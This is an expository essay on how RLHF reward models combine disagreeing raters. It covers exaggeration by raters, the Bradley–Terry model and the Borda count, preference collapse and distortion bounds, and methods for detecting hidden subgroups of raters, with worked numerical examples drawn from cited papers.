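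The usual reply, that rough comparisons are often good enough, works when the difference in stakes is very large. Most of us are confident that a broken leg is worse for one person than a slow web page is for another, even without a precise ratio. The reply doesn't help in close cases like this one, where the answer depends on precision that nobody has.

#### Exaggeration once intensity pays

Even an accurate signal may become inaccurate once people know how it affects the result. If the ten really valued A at 8, B should win because its average value would be higher, but the ten could make A win by reporting 10.

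The ninety can exaggerate too. If they all report 0 for A and 10 for B, the averages become 1.0 for A and 9.0 for B. When everyone exaggerates as much as the scale allows, averaging the ratings gives the same winner as a majority vote. When only some people exaggerate, they gain influence at the expense of those who answer honestly.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in chatbot training. In its example, one rater who disagrees strongly with all the others pretends to care about a feature of the responses that no one cares about. This is enough to make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

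A method is strategyproof if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with *k* raters achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total welfare in the worst case. For 40 raters, that is 2.5%. Such a method must in effect either obey one particular rater or choose between two fixed options, and either approach could give a terrible result for nearly everyone. Real groups of raters will rarely be so badly divided, so the bound limits what a method can guarantee but doesn't predict how well it will usually perform.

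Under stronger assumptions, an approximately strategyproof method is to estimate each rater's preferences separately and take the median. If nine raters give politeness a weight of 2 and a tenth gives it 100, the mean is 11.8 but the median is still 2. This protects the group if the tenth rater is lying, but if the 100 is honest, that rater's strong preference has no effect on the result.

Wojtowicz and colleagues examined rules that count only which side each person takes. Nobody can gain by exaggerating under such rules, but a majority with weak preferences can override a minority with strong ones, and in theory the loss of welfare has no limit. They did not find losses of this kind in four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot responses and trolley problems. That is only mildly reassuring, because they estimated the strength of people's preferences from their choices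 between pairs of options. By this measure, a person who chooses consistently appears to have strong preferences, even if the choices hardly matter to them.

Quadratic voting discourages exaggeration in another way, because exaggerating on one issue leaves people with less influence on others. However, it needs reliable identity checks. One person with 100 credits can buy ten votes on an issue, but the same 100 credits spread over 100 fake accounts would buy 100 votes.

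### Four cases

#### A student who needs information about financial aid

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps school students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. The majority benefits slightly, while some low-income students lose information they rely on to work out how to afford college.

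The argument for weighting is strongest here. If 80% of users find the information a nuisance and 20% need it, including it increases total welfare whenever the benefit to a student who needs it is more than four times the nuisance to one who doesn't. The true ratio is probably far higher, so a rough comparison is enough. The students also have little reason to exaggerate. But a poll might still miss the strength of their interest, because some of them don't yet know what the grant is worth to them. A developer would learn more by asking about need, or looking at what happened to applicants, than by only asking users how strongly they feel.

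#### A partisan rater

A committed partisan might rate every item on the party's programme "extremely important". Cavaillé and colleagues warn that some of these answers are lip service to the party, so a rating scale may exaggerate how much the person cares. A limited budget of credits to spend across the items would force the partisan to choose between them, and those choices would be more informative than the ratings.

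Weighting ratings by strength of preference makes sense for choices about what people want, but not for judgements about what is true. A false fact-check doesn't become more accurate because its supporters would be sincerely upset to see it removed.

#### A user attached to one chatbot

Suppose someone has talked to the same chatbot every day for a year and is distressed that the company plans to withdraw it. The loss may be large, and it falls on the person who reports it, so the company has good reason to keep the old version available or give plenty of notice. But the loss does little to justify moving the chatbot up a public ranking, because other people use the ranking to find what would suit them, and most of them don't share the attachment.

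If users' strong attachment to a chatbot gave it more weight in training or rankings, developers would profit from making users dependent. The users' preference would still be real, but the product would have helped create it.

#### A group that wants to restrict others

Suppose ten people want to ask a chatbot about contraception, and being able to is worth 5 to each of them. Forty others would never ask but strongly want to stop anyone else from asking, and a ban is worth 10 to each of them. A simple total favours the ban by 400 to 50, even if everyone is sincere and the numbers are comparable between people.

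Some philosophers would leave the 400 out. Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about a person's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should have. He objected that counting external preferences is double counting, because each of the forty would have a say over their own life and a second say over the lives of the ten. The ten's interests would then count for less because other people disapprove of them. The economist John Harsanyi, who thought that society should maximise total welfare, also excluded hostile preferences such as envy and malice. If only personal preferences count, the ten win by 50 to 0.

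The main objection is that excluding all external preferences also excludes kind ones, such as a wish that strangers should get medical care. Excluding only the hostile ones avoids this, but then someone has to decide which ones are hostile, and the forty may sincerely believe they are protecting people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn more generally that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

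A wish to restrict others can be purely personal rather than external. A woman may want a chatbot to refuse to help people track their former partners because she could be the one they track, and her safety belongs in the total. An ordinary preference comparison would record her choice the same way as the choice of someone who merely disapproves, so a developer who wanted to treat the two differently would have to ask raters for their reasons.

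## How a reward model combines people who disagree

Developers fit one reward model to all of their raters' choices, usually without knowing the reasons behind them. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not part of the reward model's input. Examples include the rater's income and whether the instructions asked for the more helpful answer or the less harmful one. Because the model gives each response a single score, it has to combine the judgements of people whose hidden contexts differ. The formula that developers use to fit the model determines how it combines them.

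### The Bradley–Terry formula

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which also produces Arena's rankings. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are the scores of responses *a* and *b*, then

chance of choosing *a* over *b* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*)))

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 5 gives over 99%. Beyond that, even a huge increase in the gap barely changes the chance, since it can't exceed 100%.

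Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. With only two responses, the fitted scores reproduce the pooled result exactly. If a share *p* of the choices went to *a*, its score minus the other response's score is ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), where ln is the natural logarithm. In the hundred-person example, A wins 10% of the comparisons if everyone votes once, so its score is 2.2 below B's. With all 390 votes, A's score is 1.2 above B's.

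When people compare three or more responses and each person follows the Bradley–Terry formula with their own scores, no single set of scores can in general describe the whole population. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves this. The fitted scores are then a compromise. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes them as the preferences of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices.

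### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the reward model's fitted scores put responses in the same order as their Borda counts, or average win rates. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response.

The proof is short. At the best fit, a small change to any one score no longer improves the match with the data. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, show that every response must then satisfy

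average win rate that the scores predict = average win rate in the data

The left side rises with the response's own score, and every response is compared against the same pool of responses. A response with a higher average win rate must therefore have a higher score. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo used the same equation in 1929 to rank players in tournaments.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the result with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

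| | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 100% | 40% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | 60% | – | 60% |
| Green | 0% | – | 40% | 20% |

Red gets the highest score, although three of the five people like blue best. Red is everyone's first or second choice, while blue is the last choice of two people. The Borda count rewards broad acceptability. Its defenders see that as a strength, because it favours compromises over options that split the group. Halpern and colleagues also give the classic criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. An and Du suggest that this may partly explain why some chatbots seem to give "the safe average", in addition to any deliberate safety training.

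Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand the Borda count can exploit it. If the three people who like blue best pretended to prefer green to red, red's average win rate would fall to 40% and blue would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues also checked the theorem in a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 was worth its own number to everyone. An option *x* above 0.8 was worth 2*x* half the time and nothing the other half, so its average value was still *x* and the best option on average was 1. But options above 0.8 lost to nearly everything half the time, so their Borda counts were much lower than those of options just below 0.8. The learned scores closely followed the Borda counts, not the average values.

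A real reward model computes all its scores with one network instead of fitting each separately, so an adjustment that improves one score can make another worse. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, because of this, a simple linear reward model can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The theorem therefore describes what the fitting would achieve in ideal conditions, and a real reward model can depart from it.

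### The financial-aid example in numbers

In the example of the chatbot for college applicants, suppose that including information about the Pell Grant costs 80% of users 1 unit each and gives the other 20% a benefit of 10 units each. (The 80% is Siththaranjan and colleagues' figure, while the 1 and the 10 are illustrative.) The average gain is

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 units per user

A developer who wanted to maximise average benefit would include the aid information. But if every user always picks the response that is better for them, the response with that information wins only 20% of comparisons. It would win the same share if the benefit were 1,000 units instead of 10, because each user's choice counts once.

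People's choices are usually less consistent than this. Suppose instead that each user follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with benefits measured in the same units as the scores. A user who loses 1 unit from the aid information still chooses it 26.9% of the time. A user who gains 10 units chooses it more than 99.99% of the time. The overall win rate is then

0.8 × 26.9% + 0.2 × 100% = 41.5%

The fitted reward is 0.34 lower for including the information than for leaving it out, because ln(0.415 ÷ 0.585) ≈ −0.34. A larger benefit to the minority can't change this, because they already choose the information almost every time.

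| Benefit to each of the 20% | Average gain | Win rate if choices are consistent | Win rate if choices are noisy | Reward gap with noisy choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.6 | 20% | 36.1% | −0.57 |
| 4 | 0 | 20% | 41.2% | −0.36 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 20% | 41.5% | −0.34 |
| 100 | 19.2 | 20% | 41.5% | −0.34 |

Noise helps the minority here because it reveals that the majority's preference is weak. If the information made each majority user only 0.1 units worse off, they would choose it 47.5% of the time and it would win 58% of all comparisons. Noisy choices therefore give some indication of how strong preferences are, but mainly when they are weak. Once a preference is strong enough to make someone's choice almost certain, the data can't show whether it is strong or overwhelming.

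A minority's size affects the reward model's scores more than how much its members need the information. If including the information benefits each user who needs it by 10 and makes the response worse by 1 for everyone else, it raises the average benefit when more than 9% of users need it. The reward model gives the response with the information a higher score only when more than about 32% need it, or more than 50% if users always choose the response that is better for them. When the share is between 9% and the reward model's threshold, the model gives the higher score to the response that omits the information, even though including it would raise the average benefit.

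Siththaranjan and colleagues make this point more generally. A response's Borda count is its percentile in each person's ranking of all the responses, averaged over people. Moving a response from the middle of someone's ranking to the top raises its percentile by the same amount whether the improvement is trivial or life-changing for that person.

### When the scores match average benefit

Siththaranjan and colleagues identified a condition under which the reward model ranks responses by average benefit. The differences between a response's value to each person and its average value must follow the same distribution for every response, and must be independent from one response to another. (A further technical condition excludes some unusual distributions.) The condition is plausible if raters share the same tastes and differ only through random error.

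The financial-aid example does not meet the condition. If leaving the information out has a value of 0 for everyone, every user's value for that response equals the average. The value of including it is 8.8 units above the average for 20% of users and 2.2 units below it for the rest.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even when the majority in every pair favours the response with the higher average value, the fitted scores can rank the responses differently from their averages. In the colour example, suppose the three people who like blue best value blue at 10, red at 1 and green at 0, while the other two value red at 2, green at 1 and blue at 0. The averages are 6 for blue, 1.4 for red and 0.4 for green. The majority prefers the colour with the higher average in each pair, yet red gets the highest fitted score.

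A better fitting method can't solve the problem in general, because the data lack the necessary information. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that for any method that learns only from anonymous comparisons, even an unlimited number, there is a population for which it ranks options wrongly by average benefit. For example, each user might always choose the option that benefits them more. If the aid information is worth 3 units to the minority, including it lowers the average benefit by 0.2. If it is worth 10, including it raises the average by 1.2. In both cases 20% of users choose it, so the datasets are identical and any method must give the same answer for both.

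Halpern and colleagues show that noisy choices leave the same ambiguity. The mixed population in the example chooses the aid information 41.5% of the time, but a uniform population in which every user lost 0.34 units from seeing it would do the same. Including the information benefits the mixed population by 1.2 units on average and harms the uniform one by 0.34. The reward model learns scores that match the uniform population, whichever population produced the data.

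### What optimisation adds

A reward gap of 0.34 is small, but the chatbot's training can greatly enlarge its effect. The training rewards high-scoring responses and includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which is the chatbot before this stage of training. In theory, the best trade-off between the two is

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty weight)

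where ∝ means "is proportional to". A small penalty weight lets the reward dominate.

Suppose the reference model includes the aid information half the time and the penalty weight is 0.1. Dividing the reward gap of 0.34 by that weight gives an exponent of 3.4, which makes the chatbot about 31 times as likely to omit the information as to include it. A 58 to 42 split among raters therefore becomes a split of about 97 to 3 in the chatbot's responses.

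| Penalty weight | Includes aid information | Leaves it out | Average benefit per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 58% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 66% | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 15% | 85% | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 3% | 97% | 0.04 |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.001 |

Before this training, the average benefit was 0.60 units per user. Every row of the table shows a lower average because the training moves the chatbot in the wrong direction, and a smaller penalty moves it further.

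*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. In the paper's example, 51% of raters prefer one response and 49% prefer another. Without any penalty, the trained chatbot always gives the first response, even though the reward model has learned the split perfectly. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that language models often gave more than 99% probability to the dominant opinion on a question.

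The penalty can also cause collapse. If the reference model includes the aid information 10% of the time, a chatbot trained with a penalty weight of 1 includes it only 7% of the time, even though responses with that information won 42% of comparisons. Xiao and colleagues tested how lopsided reference models are by generating pairs of responses with two small language models. In many pairs, the reference model was almost certain to prefer one response, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is partly responsible. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word parts, so a longer response usually has a much lower probability, whatever its quality.

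Xiao and colleagues replaced the usual penalty with a term that rewards variety, so that the chatbot's responses would follow the reward model's proportions. A measure of the mismatch between the two fell by 29% for one model and 41% for the other. This addresses the exaggeration of the majority's lead, but it doesn't recover how strongly anyone holds a preference. In the financial-aid example, a chatbot that matched the proportions perfectly would include the information 42% of the time, for an average benefit of 0.50 units, compared with 1.2 units if it included the information every time.

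### The answer nobody strongly wants

A reward model can also favour a response that is nobody's strong preference. Shirali and colleagues give an example about the length of summaries, in which three equally large groups value the options as follows:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
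| Slightly prefers medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium summaries have the lowest average value but the highest Borda count. Against long summaries, they lose nearly every time among people who love long ones, but usually win in the other two groups. The same pattern holds against short summaries. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula, medium wins only 50.3% of its comparisons. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a chatbot that starts out writing each length equally often would be trained to write medium summaries 36% of the time. If raters always chose the option they valued more, medium would win two-thirds of its comparisons, and the chatbot would write medium summaries 99.8% of the time.

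Whether this is a failure depends on the developer's aim. Medium summaries reduce the average benefit by a quarter, but they give everyone some benefit, while long or short summaries give two of the three groups none. A developer who cared most about the worst-served users would also choose medium. But the reward model doesn't give those users priority, and in the financial-aid example the same method fails the users with the most to lose.

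### Results that depend on which responses were compared

A response's Borda count depends on the responses it is compared with, so changing those can change the ranking. If the five people had compared only red and blue, blue would have won by three to two. Adding green makes red the winner, although nobody prefers green to red. If red and blue are sampled equally often, red overtakes blue once green makes up more than 20% of the sampled responses.

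Shirali and colleagues found that a much smaller change can be enough. In their example, two equally large groups value three responses:

| Group | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Second half | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average value. It also comes first in the fitted ranking when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common. If response 3's share rises to 4%, response 1 comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Unlimited data would not remove this effect. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same weakness because it also ranks responses by Borda count.

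Shirali and colleagues used a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers, from "very likely" to "not at all likely", as the options and political leaning as the hidden context. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although each political group ranked it second or third. Ranking by average value put "not at all likely" first. Modestly changing how often each answer appeared as an opponent changed the Borda winner. The researchers selected this question and had to assume a formula to turn survey answers into values, so the example shows that real divisions of opinion can produce a reversal, but not how often they do.

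Chatbots make this problem worse because they often produce many versions of the same answer. If one answer appears in ten wordings, it counts as ten opponents for every other answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. This makes the scores less sensitive to near-copies, but someone still has to decide when two responses are similar enough to count as copies.

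Leaderboards have the same problem. Gölz and colleagues point out that Arena shows new and highly ranked chatbots more often than others, so each chatbot's score may depend partly on which chatbots it was compared with.

### How much average benefit can be lost

Gölz and colleagues measure the potential loss with a ratio called distortion:

distortion = highest possible average benefit ÷ average benefit after training

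Distortion compares the average benefit users could have had with the average benefit they get, in the worst possible population. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and 3 means users could have had three times as much benefit on average. When training limits how far the chatbot may move from the reference model, the comparison is with the best chatbot within that limit.

Each user's benefit from a response lies between 0 and 1. Users choose according to a version of the Bradley–Terry formula in which the gap in benefit is multiplied by a number β (beta). The larger β is, the more reliably people choose what is better for them, but the worst-case loss also grows. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) explain in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that perfectly reliable choices no longer reveal how strong a preference is.

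The results use the quantity

*D*(β) = (β ÷ 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) ÷ (1 − exp(−β))

which is close to β ÷ 2 unless β is small. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below *D*(β), even with unlimited users. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a chatbot to hold its own in comparisons with any alternative chatbot, achieves this limit. Standard methods do worse.

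| Method | Limit on moving from the reference model | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | With or without | *D*(β), or about β/2 |
| Standard training | Without | At least about β for large β, and at most *D*(β)², or about β²/4 |
| Standard training | With | At least *e*^Ω(β), meaning that it grows exponentially with β |
| Standard training, if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently | With | No upper limit |

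If β is 10, *D*(β) is 5, so Nash learning guarantees at least a fifth of the best possible average benefit. Standard training without a limit guarantees only a twenty-fifth.

The financial-aid example fits this framework after some rescaling. Let β be 10, and suppose the information is worth 1 to users who need it and leaving it out is worth 0.1 to everyone else. The average benefit is then 0.2 with the information and 0.08 without it, so a chatbot that always leaves it out has a distortion of 2.5 for this population. Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable by using a similar population, in which a small minority cares greatly about one response and the majority slightly prefers all the others. They choose the group sizes so that every response wins exactly half its comparisons, which makes it impossible to identify the valuable response from the data.

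#### When a tiny minority prevails

The exponential loss arises from the opposite problem, in which the result favours a very small group with strong preferences. To illustrate Gölz and colleagues' proof, suppose that β is 10 and that 9,997 of 10,000 users get a benefit of 1 from response *c*, 0.1 from *a* and nothing from *b*. The other three get 1 from *b* and nothing from *a* or *c*. Almost every comparison involves *c*, because *a* and *b* each come up only one ten-thousandth as often as *c*.

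Response *a* wins about 2.7 of every 10,000 comparisons against *c*, and *b* wins about 3.5. The three enthusiasts supply most of *b*'s wins because they almost always choose it. The reward model therefore scores *b* above *a*, even though the average benefit from *a* is more than 300 times as high.

This does no harm if the chatbot can learn to write *c*, which has the highest score. But suppose the reference model almost never writes *c*, and the limit on changes prevents the chatbot from writing it much more often. In that case, the training favours *b* over *a*.

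The example depends on an extreme mismatch between the responses in the comparisons and those the chatbot normally writes. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether an exponential loss is possible when the two match. Developers who collect comparisons on their chatbot's own recent responses may therefore avoid such a large loss.

Worst-case figures are also a poor guide to typical losses. Brodkey and colleagues tested Nash learning on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.28, meaning that the best fixed choice for that group would have given it 28% more benefit. A method that used information about group membership reduced the distortion to 1.08. Nash learning's guarantee covers only the average over the whole population, so a subgroup can do much worse than the guaranteed level.

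### Does training at least respect majorities?

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial defence of standard training. Such training can violate basic principles of voting, such as the rule that an option that beats every other option head to head should win, yet it works well in practice. The paper's explanation is that developers usually pay only one person to judge each pair of responses, so the recorded result for each pair is 100 to 0 instead of, say, 60 to 40.

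They proved that standard training follows the majority under this condition. If one response beats all the others in the recorded comparisons, it gets the highest score. If the recorded results form a complete ranking, the scores reproduce it. When several people judge each pair, developers can get the same guarantee by keeping only the majority verdict. The scores then follow the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of head-to-head contests they win. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce their data to majority verdicts.

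The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because only one person judges each pair and that person's choice counts as the majority. Suppose a different person, chosen at random from a large population with the same preferences as the five, judges each pair of colours. Blue beats both other colours in the recorded data only 36% of the time, even though 60% of the population likes it best. Red beats both others 40% of the time. In the remaining 24% of cases, blue beats red, red beats green and green beats blue, so there is no winner and the guarantee doesn't apply.

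A reward model also has to apply what it learns from one prompt to similar prompts. If a thousand students ask about paying for college and one rater judges each pair of answers, the model is in effect trained on a thousand votes on much the same question. The pooled win rates then matter again, and so does the Borda count. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* describes the agreement with majority rule as largely incidental, since it results from the cost of hiring more raters.

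Even a method that followed the true majority perfectly would leave out the aid information. Keeping only majority verdicts would be worse for the students who need that information, because a 58 to 42 split would become 100 to 0 in the training data, and the reward gap would grow from 0.34 until something else in training stopped it.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* proposes a further standard, under which a chatbot's responses should reflect each subgroup's preferences in proportion to its size. If 60% of people prefer one response and 40% prefer another, the chatbot should give the first 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time. Standard training can fail to do this. Responding proportionally means the chatbot still gives the minority's answer sometimes, but if it doesn't know who is asking, only 52% of users would get the response they prefer, compared with 60% if everyone got the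 majority's choice.

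## Detecting subgroups when raters are anonymous

Before developers can serve a subgroup differently, they have to find out that it exists. If raters have said who they are, an analyst can compare known groups directly. This is impossible with many preference datasets, because each record contains only a prompt, two responses and the winner. The records are so anonymous that they don't even show whether two choices came from the same person.

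### What anonymous choices leave open

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out how much an analyst can learn from anonymous choices between two responses when raters have to pick one. They describe the raters by three quantities:

- The lean is the share of preferences for one response minus the share for the other. It runs from −1 to 1.
- Persistent disagreement is the variance of individual raters' leans. A rater who would pick the same response every time has a lean of 1 or −1, and one who would pick each response half the time has a lean of 0.
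- The no-preference share is how often raters find the responses equal, can't compare them or would rather not answer, even if the form makes them choose.

If people without a preference pick at random, the choices reveal the lean and nothing else. A 50–50 result means a lean of 0, which fits three very different populations:

| Raters behind a 50–50 result | Persistent disagreement | No-preference share |
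|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random from one moment to the next | 0 | 0 |
| Two equal camps never change their minds | 1 | 0 |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form demands a choice | 0 | 1 |

Collecting more choices doesn't help tell the three populations apart, because each keeps producing a 50–50 split. But a developer should treat them differently. Two groups with firm, opposing preferences may need different answers, while people with no preference may need a clearer question or none.

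A lopsided result narrows the possibilities, because

persistent disagreement ≤ 1 − no-preference share − lean²

A 90–10 result has a lean of 0.8, so persistent disagreement could be from 0 to 0.36. The no-preference share could be up to 20%.

Pooled ratings can even favor the wrong response if raters without a preference don't pick at random. Suppose 25% of raters prefer the longer of two responses, 35% prefer the shorter one, and 40% have no preference but pick the longer one because it looks more thorough. The longer response wins 65% to 35%, although more raters prefer the shorter one.

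### Asking the same person twice

Saravanan and colleagues proved that repeating a question can isolate the persistent part of disagreement:

disagreement between different raters − disagreement of raters with themselves = persistent disagreement ÷ 2

Two people can disagree because of their lasting views or because of passing error. When one person answers the same question twice, only passing error can make the answers differ. Subtracting the disagreement within one person's answers from the disagreement between people therefore leaves the effect of lasting views.

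In a 90–10 result, the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, whatever the explanation. The chance that raters disagree with themselves depends on the explanation:

| Raters behind a 90–10 result | Different raters disagree | Raters disagree with themselves | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm tenth dissents | 18% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Everyone errs a tenth of the time | 18% | 18% | 0 |
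| 80% are firm and 20% pick at random | 18% | 10% | 0.16 |

In the last row, persistent disagreement is well above zero even though nobody prefers the losing response. The disagreement comes from a lasting difference between people who prefer the winning response and people who have no preference, so the gap alone doesn't show that a subgroup prefers the losing response.

Giving raters the same comparison twice would also help the developer distinguish two populations from the financial-aid example that look identical in anonymous comparisons. In both, raters choose the response with aid information 41.5% of the time, so two different raters disagree 49% of the time. If everyone has the same slight dislike of the information, raters also disagree with themselves 49% of the time. If a fifth of them need it and the rest mildly dislike it, raters disagree with themselves only 31% of the time.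 From this lower rate, the developer could tell that the population is divided, but not how much the minority needs the information.

Small groups are much harder to detect when raters also make ordinary errors. If everyone errs 10% of the time and 2% of raters prefer the response that the rest reject, two different raters will disagree 20.5% of the time, and one rater answering the same question twice will give different answers 18% of the time. About 900 people would have to answer twice before the margin of error on the 18% shrank to 2.5 percentage points, the gap between the two rates.

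The formula also assumes that only a person's lasting views link their two answers. People who remember their first answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make passing errors look like lasting views. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data, which has no memory effects. They also caution that a lasting difference may come from how people understand the task, since a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" would also answer consistently when asked again.

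Real datasets rarely contain the information the formula requires. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two chatbot responses on a five-point scale. When they rated a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, their new rating was always within one point of the old one. Different annotators agreed much less, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Annotators probably had stable but different ideas of when two texts mean the same thing. However, the two results aren't directly comparable, because alpha corrects for chance agreement and "within one point" is a lenient standard on a five-point scale.

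When *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated comparisons, participants picked the same side again 68% of the time overall. But each participant judged answers to their own past questions, which drew on their own personal details, so the study doesn't measure how often different people agree on the same pair. It shows that one person's choices vary a lot from one time to the next, but not how much lasting disagreement there is between people.

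### Letting raters abstain

A "no preference" button measures the no-preference share directly. In the 50–50 example, all the raters would press it if they had no preference, but none would if they were wavering or divided into camps. The misleading 65–35 result would become 25% for the longer response, 35% for the shorter one and 40% for neither.

Abstentions don't distinguish wavering raters from firm camps, because both groups choose even when they could abstain. Repeating a forced choice does, but it doesn't distinguish wavering raters from people with no preference, because both answer at random. An analyst who needs to distinguish all three groups therefore has to collect both kinds of data. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulations, a rule for deciding whether to average out disagreement, personalise the answers or ask for more information worked little better than chance on anonymous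 choices. It became reliable for all three decisions only when it used both repeats and abstentions.

A single button still combines several reactions. A rater might press it because both responses are good, or because one is more accurate and the other kinder and they can't weigh accuracy against kindness. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare" would show how common each reaction is. Repeating some questions with these buttons would also let an analyst check whether the same people keep abstaining, and whether they lean one way when they do choose.

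Such reactions are common enough to matter. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 148 of the 821 judgements that passed quality checks (18%) were "about the same". Ghafouri and colleagues recommend offering an "unsure" option and not penalising raters who use it. Some raters will choose it to save effort, so a high rate of "unsure" answers may reflect boredom as well as hard questions.

### Sorting raters into groups

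Repeating a question can show that raters have lasting disagreements without showing what the groups are. Suppose the result is 50–50, and raters disagree with themselves 32% of the time. Half of the raters might favour one response 80% of the time while the other half favour its rival 80% of the time. The same figures would result if 18% of raters always chose the first response, 18% always chose the second, and the remaining 64% picked at random.

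To learn more, an analyst has to see several answers from each person. A random ID number is enough to link each rater's answers without revealing names.

Even one anonymous ranking of three responses shows how the same rater judged several pairs. Suppose half of raters rank three colours red, green, blue and the other half rank them blue, green, red. Every pair splits 50–50, just as it would if all six possible orders were equally common. Complete rankings reveal the two groups because only two of the six orders appear.

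Pairwise choices can reveal hidden types of rater if each person makes many comparisons and the analyst can tell which comparisons came from the same person. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Clustering and Inference From Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that an algorithm can then sort nearly all raters into the correct groups, provided that everyone in a group has the same underlying preferences and the groups are of equal size. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states that pairwise choices can't identify hidden types and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary, which is too strong in this case.

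#### Mixture models

A mixture model treats the raters as a blend of a few groups, each with its own scores for the responses. A common way to fit it is to alternate between assigning raters and estimating scores:

1. Choose a number of groups and guess each group's size and scores.
2. For each rater, calculate the probability of belonging to each group, given that rater's answers.
3. Re-estimate each group's size and scores, counting each rater in proportion to those probabilities.
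4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Step 2 needs many answers per person when a group is small. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters belong to a minority. On questions that divide the groups, its members give the minority answer 80% of the time and everyone else gives it 20% of the time. Even if the model already knew all this, a few answers would not identify the members:

| Answers given, all on the minority's side | Expected number from the 980 | Expected number from the 20 | Chance of being in the minority |
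|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 16 | 8% |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 7 | 95% |

After three questions that divide the groups, nearly half of the people who have given only minority answers belong to the majority. After five, giving only minority answers is a reliable sign of belonging to the minority, but only about seven of the 20 minority members have done so. The others have given at least one majority answer. A typical minority member would have to answer about eight of these questions before we could be 95% sure that they belong to the minority. If only one question in ten divides the groups, each person would have to answer about 80 questions in total.

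#### Clustering rating patterns

Wu and colleagues' algorithm first calculates each response's wins minus losses for each rater. This reduces noise by summarizing the results in fewer numbers. With ten responses, for example, it uses ten net-win counts per rater instead of 45 pairs. The algorithm then groups raters with similar counts and fits a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group. Wu and colleagues showed that the fitted scores stay close to the truth even if a few raters are put in the wrong group.

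When there are about as many responses as raters, the number of comparisons each rater has to make grows with the square of the number of groups, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes equal groups, so it covers a 2% group only if there are 50 groups of that size. Each rater would then have to make about 625 times as many comparisons as with two groups. That many comparisons are enough for a guarantee, but a practical analysis may need far fewer.

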